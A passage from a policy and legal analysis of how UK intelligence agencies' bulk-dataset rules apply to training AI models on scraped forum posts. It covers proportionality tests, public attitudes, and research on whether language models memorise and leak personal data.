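The Act clearly supports looking at all the circumstances. Treating intended use as one of them is more debatable, because section 226A refers to the "nature" of the dataset, which does not change when an engineer uses it instead of an analyst. The code gives "nature" a broad meaning that includes the wider circumstances. This reading is strained but not absurd, since people often accept one use of their information and object to another. A patient may be happy for a hospital to use her scan to train a cancer detector but furious if it gives the scan to her employer.

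While the code was still a draft, IPCO discussed the point with others and agreed that intended use is relevant. IPCO added in its 2024 annual report that building a model does not necessarily indicate a low expectation of privacy, and warned that the model's purpose "might actually suggest the contrary".

An engineer could train two different models on the same posts, one that matches English questions to Arabic answers and one that identifies anonymous writers from their spelling and turns of phrase. The training calculations might be almost identical, and the engineer might have no interest in any particular author. But someone who posts under a false name could reasonably object much more strongly to having her posts used to train the second model, because it might later expose her or people like her.

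An agency could answer that building the identification tool exposes nobody, and that the law controls its later use on particular people. This argument has some merit, especially for an early experiment that might never work. But the case for lighter treatment depends on how the agency intends to use the data. If a harmless purpose can lower the expectation of privacy, it would be odd to ignore a threatening one. The final code kept the example in which capability development supports the case for lighter treatment, but did not add IPCO's warning that it might weaken that case.

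Anderson's team thought that the nature of training might support lighter oversight, but the agencies did not press the argument and he made no recommendation on it. The claim that training intrudes less does not account for the posts that staff read for labelling, or for anything the model memorises. An agency that relies on the absence of human readers in its application should state how many posts staff will read and how it will test for memorisation.

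Even if training is less intrusive, people may still have more than a low expectation of privacy. Using a therapist's notes to train a model may be less intrusive than reading them for gossip, but the notes are still private. The code limits its claim to "some data" but doesn't specify which. A sensible limit would be datasets that nearly qualify on the five factors, such as public posts from a little-known site. If the argument also covered leaked medical records, the test would exclude very little.

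Using the argument that training is not very intrusive to decide which rules apply can also reduce scrutiny of a project. Under Part 7, an agency would use this argument to persuade a minister and a judge that the project is proportionate. Under Part 7A, if the same argument is accepted, the project can go ahead without the minister's approval, and the judge does not review whether it is proportionate. That may be acceptable for encyclopaedia articles, but it is harder to justify the closer a dataset comes to ordinary private life.

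Anderson called the deregulation "relatively minor" partly because it would affect only a small minority of datasets. His figures of 20% and 8% described what the agencies held in 2023, before they had developed an argument about training. If datasets that would otherwise fail the test can qualify because of their intended use, the true shares may be higher, and they could rise further if an agency collects more text for AI. IPCO could check this by asking each agency how many of its Part 7A datasets would still qualify if their intended use were ignored.

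### Categories defined by their use

Under paragraph 5.9 of *Bulk personal datasets*, a category can be based on how an agency intends to use the data. The code cites section 226BA(3) of the Act and gives the example of datasets for "research and capability development". The agency cannot use data in such a category for anything else without separate authority.

Combined with the argument about training, this could allow an agency to add new datasets for building models without further judicial approval, if it first persuades a commissioner to approve the category. The agency can obtain that approval before it has any datasets to put in the category, so the commissioner may have to judge the description without seeing an example. An application for a category also needs less information than one for a single dataset. It must describe the category and explain why the datasets would meet the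 test, but the code does not require the agency to show that any particular training run is necessary and proportionate.

The commissioner must still consider whether the test applies to any dataset that falls within the category, so the code's short description, "datasets for research and capability development", is hard to defend on its own. It could include stolen therapy records if an engineer wanted to train a model on them. That use alone is very unlikely to make the records less private, so the description almost certainly covers data that fails the test.

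A safer category would describe both the data and the model. It might cover text that anyone can read without an account, exclude sites mainly about health, religion or sexuality, and allow only the training and testing of translation and search models. If a commissioner can easily think of a plainly private dataset that fits the description, the agency should narrow the description. This does not guarantee a good decision every time, but it gives a judge who has seen none of the data something concrete to test.

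Shortly before the new regime began, the agencies asked IPCO to review some draft applications, and IPCO raised concerns about how they defined categories. It did not publish the drafts or explain what was wrong, so it is unclear whether any of them involved machine learning. It did say that the agencies would have to satisfy a Judicial Commissioner that a category for capability development had "appropriate parameters". This suggests that IPCO would not accept a general reference to AI research, although a commissioner must decide each application on its facts.

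An overseer should also watch what happens after approval. If a dataset first needed a commissioner's individual approval, the agency can later renew its authorisation under a category without that approval. If a category lapses or the agency cancels it, the authorisations that relied on it normally continue for three months, unless the agency renews or cancels them sooner. The agency can use that time to put its records in order, but it could also finish training a model on the data.

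### Applying the test to the forum

Suppose that the forum is one of the largest in its language and that its users know anyone can read it without registering. Researchers have published many studies of the posts. The agency copied only the public pages and left out boards about illness and religion. The engineer will use the posts to train a model that searches documents by meaning, and analysts will have no access to her copy.

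This version has a good case for Part 7A on the ordinary factors. The posts had no editor, but the people who wrote them chose to publish them, and the posts are widely known and already in use. Some will mention relatives or neighbours who never agreed to be mentioned, so the agency should estimate how common this is and remove the most revealing examples. The model's harmless purpose adds some support, but the case doesn't depend on it.

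Now suppose the forum is small and readers need a free account. Most users write under false names about debt, divorce and local politics. Nobody has studied the site, and many users have deleted old posts since the agency copied them. The engineer wants to train a model that recognises the same writer under different names.

The agency's best argument for the lighter rules is probably that anyone could have registered and read the posts. But the subjects are personal, the audience was limited, and the deletions suggest that some authors no longer want the posts to be public. The model would also threaten the anonymity that people relied on when they wrote them. Even if the project is only capability development, the agency should apply under Part 7, where a minister and a commissioner would both consider whether it is proportionate.

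Most real cases will probably fall between these two. If the small forum's posts were for a translation model, the engineer could argue that using them for training lowers an already modest expectation of privacy, and the code allows that argument. An overseer should want a Judicial Commissioner to consider the dataset individually, with a sample of the posts and a full description of the model, rather than let the agency place it in a broad category.

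If the analyst searches the same posts for her suspect's username, training is no longer their only use. An authorisation that allows both uses can cover her search if the posts qualify on the ordinary factors. If they qualify only because of the engineer's purpose, she needs separate authority, probably a Part 7 warrant.

The agency could then hold two identical copies of the forum, the engineer's under Part 7A and the analyst's under Part 7. It seems strange that people could have a low expectation of privacy in one copy and a higher one in the other, and someone who thinks intended use is irrelevant would take this as proof that the code is wrong. The better defence of the code is that the law often allows one use of information and forbids another. But the restriction then has to work in practice, so the engineer's copy should sit on a system that analysts cannot search, with a log of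 who has opened it, and the agency should not be able to move it into ordinary use by changing a label.

It is also unclear when capability development ends. It clearly includes training the model and testing it on the 400,000 posts the engineer set aside. The code does not specify whether it also includes a trial on live intercepted messages, or whether using the finished model in an investigation is a further use of the forum data. An authorisation should settle both questions, because "sole use" means little if the agency can define it after the training run.

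### The dispute since the code

The Home Office published the draft code for consultation in October 2024 and encouraged the agencies to follow it immediately. According to IPCO, the Investigatory Powers Commissioner raised concerns about relying on drafts before the consultation had ended and Parliament had approved them. He recognised that the government had strong operational reasons and accepted that the decision was for ministers. Until the code came into force in June 2025, the agencies were working with guidance that Parliament had not approved, including the disputed paragraphs on machine learning.

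Privacy International's *Response to the inquiry of the UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* (2025) complains more broadly that for nearly a decade the government had missed "numerous opportunities to develop legal bases for the use of AI tools" while pressing ahead with deployment. Part 7A is a good example. Parliament could have decided how model training should affect privacy protections when it amended the Act in 2024, but section 226A does not mention training, and the only official explanation of its effect is in a code.

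The government can partly defend addressing machine learning in the code rather than the Act. Both Houses had to approve the code, and it interprets a provision that requires agencies to consider all the circumstances. Codes are also easier to update than Acts, which is useful when technology changes quickly. But members of Parliament could only accept or reject the code as a whole, so they could not amend the paragraph on machine learning, for example by adding IPCO's warning about a model's purpose. This hardly matters for a newspaper archive, which would qualify for the lighter rules anyway. But if training is the reason a more private dataset is exempt from the double lock, Parliament should have decided that in the Act.

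In November 2026, Privacy International's full report, *Artificial Intelligence Agencies*, went further than the accompanying essay in criticising the agencies' use of AI. It concluded that the Investigatory Powers Act leaves "serious gaps" and that the agencies can also be exempt from safeguards in data protection, human rights and equality law. It recommended making some existing safeguards more effective and prohibiting certain uses of AI, especially in automated decision-making. Such a ban would govern what an agency does with a finished model, so Parliament would need to deal separately with how a Judicial Commissioner should decide whether forum posts are less private when an engineer trains on them.

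IPCO also wants longer-term reform, for more practical reasons. It called the current law a "complex patchwork" that is difficult to apply to real operations and to oversee, and urged the Home Office to consider a more unified code of law. Anderson had already expected that AI and other changes would require replacing the Act completely for the 2030s.

The government could settle the narrower dispute much sooner. A short amendment to section 226A could list intended use as a sixth factor, state that it can raise or lower the expectation of privacy, and require individual judicial approval whenever a dataset qualifies only because of that factor. Agencies could still use news archives and encyclopaedias quickly, and the need to do so was the strongest part of their case in 2023.

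Until then, IPCO could publish more about how the agencies use Part 7A. The agencies must already record how many individual authorisations they grant without prior judicial approval and which datasets they hold in each category. Annual totals, with a separate figure for capability development, would show whether the lighter rules still cover only a small minority of datasets. Publishing these totals would be unlikely to help anyone evade surveillance.

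## Weighing whether a training run is necessary and proportionate

Once an authoriser knows which legal power covers the forum posts, she still has to decide whether the agency should train on them. The training must be necessary for one of the agency's lawful functions, not merely convenient. It must also be proportionate, meaning that the expected benefit justifies the intrusion on everyone affected.

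British judges divide the decision into four questions, which they take from a 2013 Supreme Court case, *Bank Mellat v HM Treasury*. Janjeva, Calder and Oswald (2023), in *Privacy Intrusion and National Security in the Age of AI*, set them out roughly as follows:

1. Is the aim important enough to justify limiting a fundamental right?
2. Is there a rational connection between the measure and the aim?
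3. Could a less intrusive measure achieve the aim?
4. Does the measure strike a fair balance between the individual's rights and the community's interests?

Their interviews showed that officials sometimes use "necessity" for the first question and sometimes for the third. The difference matters for the forum project because the engineer could easily prove that analysts need a better way to search Arabic documents without proving that she needs 40 million people's posts to build one.

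### When the benefit is a future tool

When the analyst searches for a username, an authoriser can weigh the intrusion against the needs of a particular investigation, with a suspect, a reason to think his posts will help and perhaps a deadline. The engineer has no such investigation to cite. Her model might help with hundreds that nobody has opened yet, or with none.

Like the third-party code, the code of practice for low-privacy datasets, *Bulk personal datasets*, lets an agency weigh the intrusion against its need for a capability. It refers to the "expected value" of a capability but gives no method for estimating it.

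An authoriser could start by listing the steps between the training run and the benefit. The model has to work, it has to beat the agency's existing tools, analysts have to use it, and the improvement has to make a difference in an operation. If each step had a 70% chance of success once the earlier ones had succeeded, the chance of all four succeeding would be 24%. The authoriser's own estimates for each step would be guesses, but comparing them would show which part of the engineer's case was weakest.

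She should also name at least one task that analysts do now, such as sorting Arabic documents from seized laptops, and say how well the model must perform to improve that work. Otherwise "better search helps national security" could justify training on almost any dataset. Janjeva and colleagues note that an imminent attack can justify a less accurate technique that intrudes on more bystanders. A general search model is rarely needed that urgently, so the agency has time to test less intrusive options.

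The agency may also argue that the training run will reduce intrusion later. Suppose analysts search 1 million intercepted messages and their current software wrongly flags 1% of them, so they read about 10,000 irrelevant messages. A model that halved the error rate would reduce that to about 5,000, both in this search and in later searches of the same size.

But if the better model led analysts to search 3 million messages, they would read 15,000 irrelevant ones, more than before. Janjeva and colleagues sensibly recommend measuring whether promised reductions in intrusion happen in practice.

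### Whether processing intrudes if nobody reads the data

How the authoriser strikes the balance will depend partly on how seriously she takes processing that no person sees. People who think it intrudes very little usually reason that privacy suffers when someone learns something about you or acts on it. They argue that software does not form opinions or gossip, and that most of the people who posted on the forum will never come to an analyst's attention, so training on their posts hardly affects them.

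The Court of Appeal gave this view some support in 2020, when Edward Bridges challenged South Wales Police's use of live facial recognition. The court considered the effect on him negligible, and held that an impact with very little weight "cannot become weightier simply because other people were also affected". An agency could make the same argument about training on 40 million posts.

People can lose privacy even if nobody reads about them. If a government recorded every conversation in the country and had software summarise them, few people would be reassured to hear that officials read only a handful of the summaries. The government could read the others whenever it wanted, and people who knew this might speak less freely.

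The opposing view is that collecting, storing and processing the data is itself intrusive, whether software or a person does it. Marion Oswald, who worked on both CETaS studies, took a similar position on collection when she presented the later one. According to Computer Weekly's *AI in national security raises proportionality and privacy concerns*, she thinks collecting data without consent is always intrusive, even if the analysis is automated and nobody sees the data.

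An agency deserves some credit for having software filter the posts instead of ordering staff to read every one. Most people who wrote the posts would surely prefer the software. One government lawyer told Janjeva and colleagues that the early stages of automated selection still invaded privacy, but thought it mattered that they did not reach "human consciousness".

The better position seems to be that training intrudes to some extent and that human reading usually makes the intrusion worse. The Bridges case does not show that the intrusion from training without human reading is always negligible. The police system automatically deleted the faces it did not match, whereas the agency would keep the posts and use them to build a lasting product. The court was also considering a complaint about the effect on one man, while an authoriser has to consider everyone in the dataset. Parliament gave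 bulk personal datasets special rules because most of the people in them are of no intelligence interest.

A law enforcement lawyer interviewed by Janjeva and colleagues suggested that an agency should not have a computer do anything it would forbid a person to do. An agency would not normally let staff read a private cancer support board to improve their vocabulary, so it should need a very good reason to let software learn from one.

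### What the public thinks

Powell, Oswald and Janjeva studied public opinion using a representative survey and a citizens' panel of 33 people (*UK Public Attitudes to National Security Data Processing*, 2025). Savanta interviewed 3,035 UK adults online for the survey between 31 October and 25 November 2024 (*Perceptions of Automated Data Sharing for National Security*, 2025). It weighted the results by age, gender, ethnicity, region and occupation, and surveyed a separate sample of 519 people aged 18 to 24.

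Support depended heavily on the purpose. These are the main figures that Biometric Update reported in *8 in 10 Brits support biometrics, personal data collection for national security*:

| Purpose of collecting and processing personal data | Support |
|---|---|
| Investigating terrorism and serious crime | 79% |
| Detecting foreign spies | 75% |
| Shaping the agencies' long-term strategy and policies | 52% |
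| Creating automated tools to predict future behaviour | 42% |
| Sharing with commercial organisations | 28% |

Another 28% opposed using personal data to train a new predictive tool, which leaves about 30% who neither supported nor opposed it. Computer Weekly put support for such tools at one in ten, perhaps because it counted only strong support. In the survey, 49% of people aged 18 to 34 and 61% of those aged 55 and over supported the agencies processing public social media posts, the closest match to the forum data.

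Powell and colleagues concluded that the public does not see automated processing as inherently less intrusive than human processing, and cares as much about accuracy and fairness as about privacy. This weakens any claim that people would obviously be content as long as nobody read their posts, but it does not establish how intrusive training is. A tool that predicts behaviour also sounds more threatening than one that searches documents, so the 42% figure may understate support for the forum project.

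In the survey, 61% of respondents said they understood the agencies' work only slightly or not at all. Carter reported in *79% Support Personal Data Being Processed to Investigate Crime* that only 15% were completely aware that agencies can collect information about people in the UK without their knowledge. He added that many people were both surprised and reassured to learn about the existing safeguards. An authoriser can reasonably use the survey as a warning about training tools, but public opinion does not determine whether a project is proportionate.

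### The factors an authoriser can use

The framework in the 2023 study consists of six groups of questions for an authoriser. Janjeva and colleagues developed it from legal research, earlier work with oversight bodies, and interviews and focus groups with 14 people, most of them practitioners. They intended it to prompt better arguments, so it does not produce a score or a verdict.

| Factor | What the authoriser should examine | The forum project |
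|---|---|---|
| Datasets | Sensitivity, detail, quality and volume, and whether anonymised or synthetic data would do | 40 million posts, some about health or politics, with no evidence yet that fewer would fail |
| Results | Accuracy, who receives the results, effects on communities, and whether they lead to more collection | Ranked documents for analysts, with possible errors on messages in dialect |
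| Human inspection | When people look at the data or results, and whether they can handle the amount | Staff read the posts they label, and analysts later read the top results |
| Tool design | Built-in bias, the minimum data needed, time before retraining, and control over thresholds | A familiar method, but slang changes and the model will need retraining |
| Data management | Access, deletion, and protection from loss or corruption | The engineer wants to keep the posts for retraining, perhaps for years |
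| Timelines and resources | Urgency, possible harm, computing power and staff | No immediate threat, so there is time for experiments |

For the forum project, the volume of data and the effects of the results probably matter most. The interviewees seldom or never mentioned details of data volume or how intrusion changes as a system covers more people. Leaving these out may be harmless when someone is examining a few search results, but an authoriser judging a training run should spend more time on both.

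*Proportionality Guidelines* (2022), from IPCO's Technology Advisory Panel, list providing training data for an established tool and developing a new one as functions that an authoriser can weigh. The panel would usually give more weight to a project's function, urgency, amount of data, sensitivity and marginal benefit (what it adds to existing data and investigations) than to storage arrangements and the number of people with access. The guidelines cover only proportionality and assume that the project has already been shown to be necessary.

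The later *AI Proportionality Assessment Aid* (2025), from IPCO's Technology Advisory Panel, covers a model from the initial idea to the use of its results. At the start, the panel wants developers to explain why they need AI rather than a set of written rules. The engineer might answer that a list of translated gun terms would handle ordinary Arabic but miss new slang. During training, she should explain what will happen to data she turns out not to need. If she adapts a bought model, she should check whether agency data could leak to the supplier. Once the model is in service, the panel suggests delivering results in stages, so that analysts can stop when they have enough.

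The aid is not the legal test of proportionality, and the panel says the questions in it have no correct answers. The aid builds on the CETaS framework, and the panel's chair, Muffy Calder, co-wrote the CETaS study. Agreement between the aid and the framework is therefore not independent evidence that these are the right factors.

An agency could answer every question carefully and still have a weak project. Janjeva and colleagues cite a concern among legal scholars that assessments made in advance may reinforce a policy's assumptions instead of challenging them. One remedy would be to assign someone outside the engineer's team to argue that the agency should not train on the posts at all.

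Converting the answers into a single intrusion score would not solve this problem. Critics quoted in the CETaS study doubt that anyone could meaningfully distinguish a 30% infringement of privacy from a 31% one. At a February 2026 workshop, which the Policing Project describes in *Bulk Data and AI*, experts were still discussing how to quantify the intensity of surveillance. Numbers are much more useful for narrower questions, such as how much accuracy the model would lose if it were trained on fewer posts.

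### Testing the alternatives

The CETaS framework and the panel's guidance raise alternatives to the full dataset as questions, but they do not report experiments that compare them. The agency should therefore run its own. It could start with a search model that anyone can download, adapt it with different sets of data, and test every version on the same documents. The results might look like these invented figures:

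| Data used to adapt the model | Relevant documents found | Relevant documents found in a minority dialect |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 52% |
| Existing public datasets | 80% | 56% |
| Synthetic posts | 79% | 55% |
| 4 million forum posts chosen at random | 84% | 63% |
| 4 million forum posts, including all those in the dialect | 84% | 71% |
| The same 4 million, with names replaced | 83% | 71% |
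| All 39.6 million forum posts available for training | 86% | 72% |

Existing public datasets are an obvious place to start because the agency does not have to scrape anyone's posts again. They may still contain personal data, and the model might learn little about slang from formal articles. But if these datasets are good enough for the task, the case for using the forum is very weak.

Synthetic posts are software-generated text that resembles real posts. They can provide labelled examples without requiring staff to read people's messages. However, if the agency trains the generator on the forum, the intrusion still happens, just at an earlier stage. The generator may also repeat parts of real posts, although differential privacy can limit how much any one record affects it. The engineer should test the search model on real documents, since a model might do very well on synthetic text and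 badly on the messages analysts receive.

Replacing each real name with an invented one takes little effort and, in this example, barely reduces accuracy. It also keeps sentences natural, whereas deleting names might leave the model worse at handling them in documents. But posts can still reveal who wrote them, so the agency should combine this step with others.

A smaller sample is often the most promising option, because the benefit of extra data usually shrinks. IPCO's Technology Advisory Panel illustrates several possible relationships between a dataset's size and its value, including one where the value levels off and one where there is no gain until the dataset reaches a certain size. Suppose each tenfold increase in posts halves the part of a model's error that more data can remove. Moving from 4 million posts to 40 million would then reduce the error half as much as moving from 400,000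 to 4 million, and would require ten times as many extra posts.

A model can be accurate on average but perform badly for a small group. If 200,000 of the 40 million posts are in the minority dialect, a random sample of 4 million would contain only about 20,000 of them. Including all 200,000 could improve accuracy for dialect speakers without using the rest of the forum's posts.

This solution intrudes more on dialect speakers, because it uses all of their posts but only about a tenth of everyone else's. The panel's 2025 aid includes a question about whether intrusion falls unevenly on particular communities in ways unrelated to the purpose. Here the unevenness is meant to make the model more accurate for dialect speakers, but that accuracy would also make them easier to monitor. An authoriser should consider both effects, and not assume that a less biased surveillance tool is always better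 for the people it covers.

She should also check whether the differences are real. If the engineer tested each version on 1,000 relevant documents, each overall score would have a margin of error of about two percentage points, so the difference between 84% and 86% might be chance. The dialect needs its own large test, since 100 documents would give a margin of about nine points.

On these figures, the 4 million selected posts with names replaced look like the best choice. The agency could object that one missed document might describe an attack, and earlier CETaS research found that intelligence analysts generally regard misses as the most serious errors. But the same argument could justify ever larger datasets even as the gains shrink. The authoriser should compare the results with the performance level the engineer named at the start. If 83% is enough to improve the sorting of seized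 documents, the agency has little reason to use another 36 million posts.

### Conditions on the training and the model

The agency cannot complete these experiments before it has authority to use some of the posts. An authoriser could approve the smaller set first and make any larger run depend on the results. Under *Bulk personal datasets*, an application must describe how the agency will use the data, so the agency can write this limit into the application, along with others:

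- The agency may use the model only to search and rank documents it already holds lawfully. Identifying anonymous writers or predicting behaviour needs a new decision.
- A person must approve any use of the model's results to train another model, and an analyst must check the original document before anyone acts on a result.
- The agency must delete the posts by a fixed date unless it can show that it still needs them for retraining. The code already requires at least one review of the data before the 12-month authorisation is renewed.
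- A foreign partner that receives the model may not pass it on without permission. The code already sets a similar rule for shared data.
- After six months, the agency must report how many messages analysts searched and read with the model, and its error rates for different dialects. It must stop using the model if the promised benefits have not appeared.

Conditions on a model's later use are easy to lose when another team copies it. The agency should attach them to the model's records, apply them to adapted versions and name a staff member to enforce them. That person also needs the power to withdraw the model, because an analyst on an urgent case may ignore conditions that an engineer agreed to two years earlier.

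An authoriser who reviews each project separately can still miss the combined effect of many models. Janjeva and colleagues suggest that an organisation count its automated systems, track how much data they process and map how they feed into one another. The engineer's application should include the relevant part of that map, so that the authoriser can see how many search models the agency already has.

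## Deciding whether the finished model still holds personal data

The agency's authority to keep the forum posts lasts 12 months, after which the agency must renew it or delete the posts. By then, the agency will also have a 4-gigabyte model trained on them. If the model is itself a bulk personal dataset, the agency needs authority to keep it and must renew that authority every year or delete the model. If it isn't, the agency can keep using the model long after deleting the posts.

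Whether the model still holds personal data also affects what the agency may do with it in the meantime. If it still contains some of the posts, an analyst who runs it on the contents of a seized laptop is arguably using those posts in an investigation. An authorisation limited to capability development would not cover that use.

### How a model comes to store a post

Most of what a model learns from the forum is general patterns that aren't about anyone in particular. For example, it learns that "year" often follows "happy new" because this reduces its error on thousands of posts. But if one woman posted her mobile number, no general pattern would predict the digits, so the model could reduce its error on them only by storing something specific to her post.

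Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, call this unintended memorisation and separate it from generalisation, which is knowledge of how text works in general. A model that completes "What is 2 to the power of 100?" correctly might have memorised the answer or might be able to do the sum. To tell the two apart, they compare the trained model with a reference model that knows the language well. The amount memorised is the number of bits that the trained model saves when a computer uses it to compress the text:

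bits memorised = log₂(1 / p(reference)) − log₂(1 / p(trained))

Here p is the probability that each model gives to the exact text, and the result counts as zero if the trained model's probability is no higher than the reference model's. A British mobile number begins with 07, which leaves nine digits to guess. A reference model would give the correct digits a probability of about one in a billion, or 30 bits. If the trained model gives them a probability of one in two, or 1 bit, it has memorised about 29 bits about this woman.

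Models are more likely to memorise text that is repeated in their training data, and larger models are more likely to memorise text than smaller ones, according to the survey of earlier research in *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026). Removing duplicate posts from forum data reduces the risk from repetition but doesn't eliminate it, because users quote each other's posts inside their own and some sign every message with their name and town.

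Unusual text is also at risk even if it appears only once. Morris and colleagues removed all duplicates from a set of mostly English passages and trained a 20-million-parameter model on more text than it could store. The model typically memorised passages with the rarest words most. It could reproduce one Japanese passage in full from a single token (a word or piece of a word), and 17 of the 20 most memorised passages contained text in languages other than English. The 2026 survey also reports that, among similar languages, models memorise more text in the less common ones. The forum posts in a minority dialect might therefore be among the data most likely to remain in the search model.

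### How researchers recover training text

Researchers usually measure memorisation by trying to extract training text from the model. They commonly give the model the first 50 tokens of a 100-token passage from its training data and check whether it produces the next 50 exactly, as *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) describes.

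*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) applied a more sensitive version to 200 books and 14 models whose parameters anyone can download. It calculated the probability that a model would produce the exact continuation, and counted a passage as extracted if this was at least one in 1,000. A passage can reach that threshold only if the model gives most of the correct tokens a high probability. Even with a 90% chance for each correct token, a model would produce all 50 only about once in 200 attempts.

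Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model had memorised only about 0.6% of passages sampled from the whole collection of books, but effectively all of *1984*. About 91% of the first Harry Potter book was in passages the model would continue exactly at least once in 100 attempts, compared with under 0.4% of *Sandman Slim*, a less famous novel in the same collection. The researchers recovered a nearly perfect copy of the Harry Potter book by starting with its first few words.

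An agency could reasonably object that copies and quotations of Harry Potter are all over the internet, while most forum posts appear once. The forum model is also much smaller. Pythia, a 12-billion-parameter model whose training data included the same collection, scored only 0.4% for Harry Potter on the same measure. So the experiment gives little reason to expect the forum model to reproduce ordinary posts. But a model can store a few items almost completely even when the average for the whole dataset is low, and an overseer who sees only the average would miss them.

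High extraction rates can mislead too, because a good model can correctly predict common phrases that were not in its training data. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) tested OLMo 2, a 32-billion-parameter model, on Wikipedia passages from its training data and on similar passages from outside it. Given the start of a passage, the model produced the next 10 tokens correctly for 7.54% of the training passages, but also for about 1.84% of the others. Roughly a quarter of the apparent extractions were therefore false positives.

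This is a good reason to be cautious about a result in *Memory Decoder at Scale* (2026). After further training on biological data, a 1.7-billion-parameter model, close in size to the engineer's, exactly reproduced the next 16 tokens in 42.4% of 1,024 training examples. The examples described what enzymes do, and such descriptions tend to follow a formula. Without a comparison on unseen descriptions, it is impossible to tell how much of the 42.4% was memorisation.

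A failed extraction also does not prove that the text is absent. In the 2026 experiments, some passages from books were much more probable than unseen text, which is evidence of memorisation, but still too improbable to appear in any realistic number of attempts. A model can therefore hold traces of a post even if nobody could, in practice, recover it by prompting. The law may treat these traces differently from a phone number that appears on the second attempt.

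### How much of the forum could fit

Morris and colleagues also estimated how much a model can store in total. They trained small models, with 100,000 to 20 million parameters, on random sequences of 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each sequence contained 704 bits of information and no patterns, so anything a model learned about it had to be memorised. As they added more sequences, the total stored rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Doubling the numerical precision of the parameters raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83.

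For the forum model, this gives:

2,000,000,000 parameters × 3.6 bits = 7.2 billion bits = 0.9 gigabytes

The model's capacity is about 2% of the 40 gigabytes that the posts take up. It could store a larger share of the posts than that, because the capacity figure refers to compressed information and ordinary text is repetitive. If good compression reduced the posts to 8 gigabytes, the model could store about 11% of them, so it still could not contain the whole forum.

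The 3.6 figure is an estimate for one kind of model under particular conditions. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) used a similar method and found about 0.8 bits per parameter. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) reports at least 2 bits for an adapter, a small set of extra parameters that engineers can train to customise an existing model. Morris and colleagues trained for a million steps, passing over their data hundreds of times or more. The forum engineer plans three passes, so her model will probably store far less than 0.9 gigabytes.

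The agency has another good argument from the same research. When Morris and colleagues trained models on much more ordinary text than they could memorise, the models relied increasingly on general patterns. Eventually they reproduced training passages no more often than unseen ones. Even when compressed, the forum's text far exceeds what the model can memorise, so a typical post is probably quite safe.

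But personal details can be very short. If 7.2 billion bits were divided equally among 39.6 million posts, each post would get 182 bits, enough for six mobile numbers. Even at 0.8 bits per parameter, each post would get 40 bits, enough for one number. A real model doesn't divide its capacity equally, and uses much of it for grammar and general knowledge. Still, if it used just a thousandth of its 0.9 gigabytes for phone numbers, it could hold 240,000 of them. The capacity calculation shows that the model cannot store everything, but it doesn't rule out that the model has stored a particular person's number.

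An agency that adapts a bought model should do this calculation for the adapter too. At 2 bits per parameter, an adapter with 20 million parameters could hold 5 megabytes, which is enough for more than a million phone numbers.

### What the model produces

Training data is usually harder to recover from a classifier than from a model that generates text. MI5's firearms detector, for example, takes a picture and returns a label or a score. It might have memorised that one odd photograph shows a rifle without storing enough detail for anyone to reconstruct the photograph. Morris and colleagues similarly explain that a common definition of memorisation for classifiers concerns the link between an example and its label, not the example itself.

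Some classifiers can still reveal personal data. A face recogniser with a separate label for each person is designed to identify the people in its training data. Some attacks use a classifier's scores to reconstruct features of its training data. Others, called membership inference attacks, estimate whether a given record was in that data.

The forum search model falls between a classifier and a model that generates text. It turns text into lists of numbers, so an analyst can't ask it to continue a post. But it learned to fill in hidden words in the first stage of training, and if the engineer saved that version, a colleague could hide a phone number in a sentence and see which digits the model supplies. The agency might also keep an index with a list of numbers for every forum post and a link to its author. That index is much more clearly personal data than the model, and the agency should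 not be allowed to keep it on the grounds that it is part of the software.

### The European dispute

The main European guidance is *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects*, from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the data protection authorities of the EU and the other European Economic Area countries. The Opinion does not bind British courts, and it interprets the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which does not govern British intelligence work. But its reasoning is useful in Britain because section 199 uses the definition of personal data in the Data Protection Act 2018, which is worded almost the same as the GDPR's.

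The EDPB concluded that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous, because information about people may remain "absorbed" in the parameters. A model counts as anonymous only if the likelihood of someone extracting personal data about people in the training set is insignificant, as is the likelihood of someone obtaining such data through ordinary questions, even by accident. Whoever assesses these likelihoods must consider all the means that the model's owner or anyone else is reasonably likely to use.

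The likelihood has to be insignificant "for any data subject", so a low average is not enough. The EDPB includes the ratio of training data to parameters among the things an organisation should document, so the capacity calculation is relevant, but the EDPB does not treat it as conclusive. It also warns that resisting known attacks does not show that a model would resist others.

A regulator may accept less testing for an internal model than for one that anybody can download. An agency would no doubt rely on this, since only vetted staff would use the forum model. But the EDPB's test also covers the means of extracting data available to the owner and to outsiders who might gain access. Few organisations are better equipped to do this than GCHQ, and a foreign service that stole the model might be equally capable.

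Hamburg's data protection commissioner had taken the opposite view five months earlier. According to HmbBfDI's *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024), a language model stores no personal data, although its outputs may contain some. The main argument was that a model breaks text into fragments that identify nobody, and learns only how often they occur together. It might split the name Mia Müller, for example, into "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller".

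A model may still hold personal data if the relationships between the fragments it stores are strong enough to reproduce a person's name and what someone wrote about her. A single fragment may not identify her, but neither does a single letter of her name in a paper file. The extraction of a nearly complete Harry Potter book from a model shows how much these numerical relationships can preserve.

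The Hamburg commissioner's second argument was stronger. Under European case law, the test is whether someone could identify a person by lawful means and without disproportionate effort, and the commissioner doubted that extraction met it. Extraction takes expertise and may be illegal, and an attacker needs the original training data to confirm that a result is genuine. These are real obstacles for an ordinary chatbot user, but they hardly apply to an agency that employs specialists, can lawfully test its own model and has the posts until it deletes them.

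The commissioner appears to have abandoned this position. *AI hot mess*, by the law professor Pesch, reports that the commissioner did so on 22 May 2025, at a court hearing in Cologne about Meta's plan to train on Facebook and Instagram posts. The official minutes do not record what the commissioner said, so Pesch relied on two people who were there, one of them on the side opposing Meta. The court allowed the training the next day. In July 2025 Germany's federal commissioner stated that language models can reproduce personal information verbatim from their training data (BfDI, 2025). *Personenbezug in großen Sprachmodellen* (Bortnikov and Gosten, 2026), a presentation by two of the federal commissioner's staff, states that the model itself contains the link to individuals, in abstract form.

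The Swiss law firm VISCHER (2024) had already rejected both Hamburg's view and the view that every language model is personal data. Its middle position fits the experiments best, and it means that nobody can settle a model's status without testing the model.

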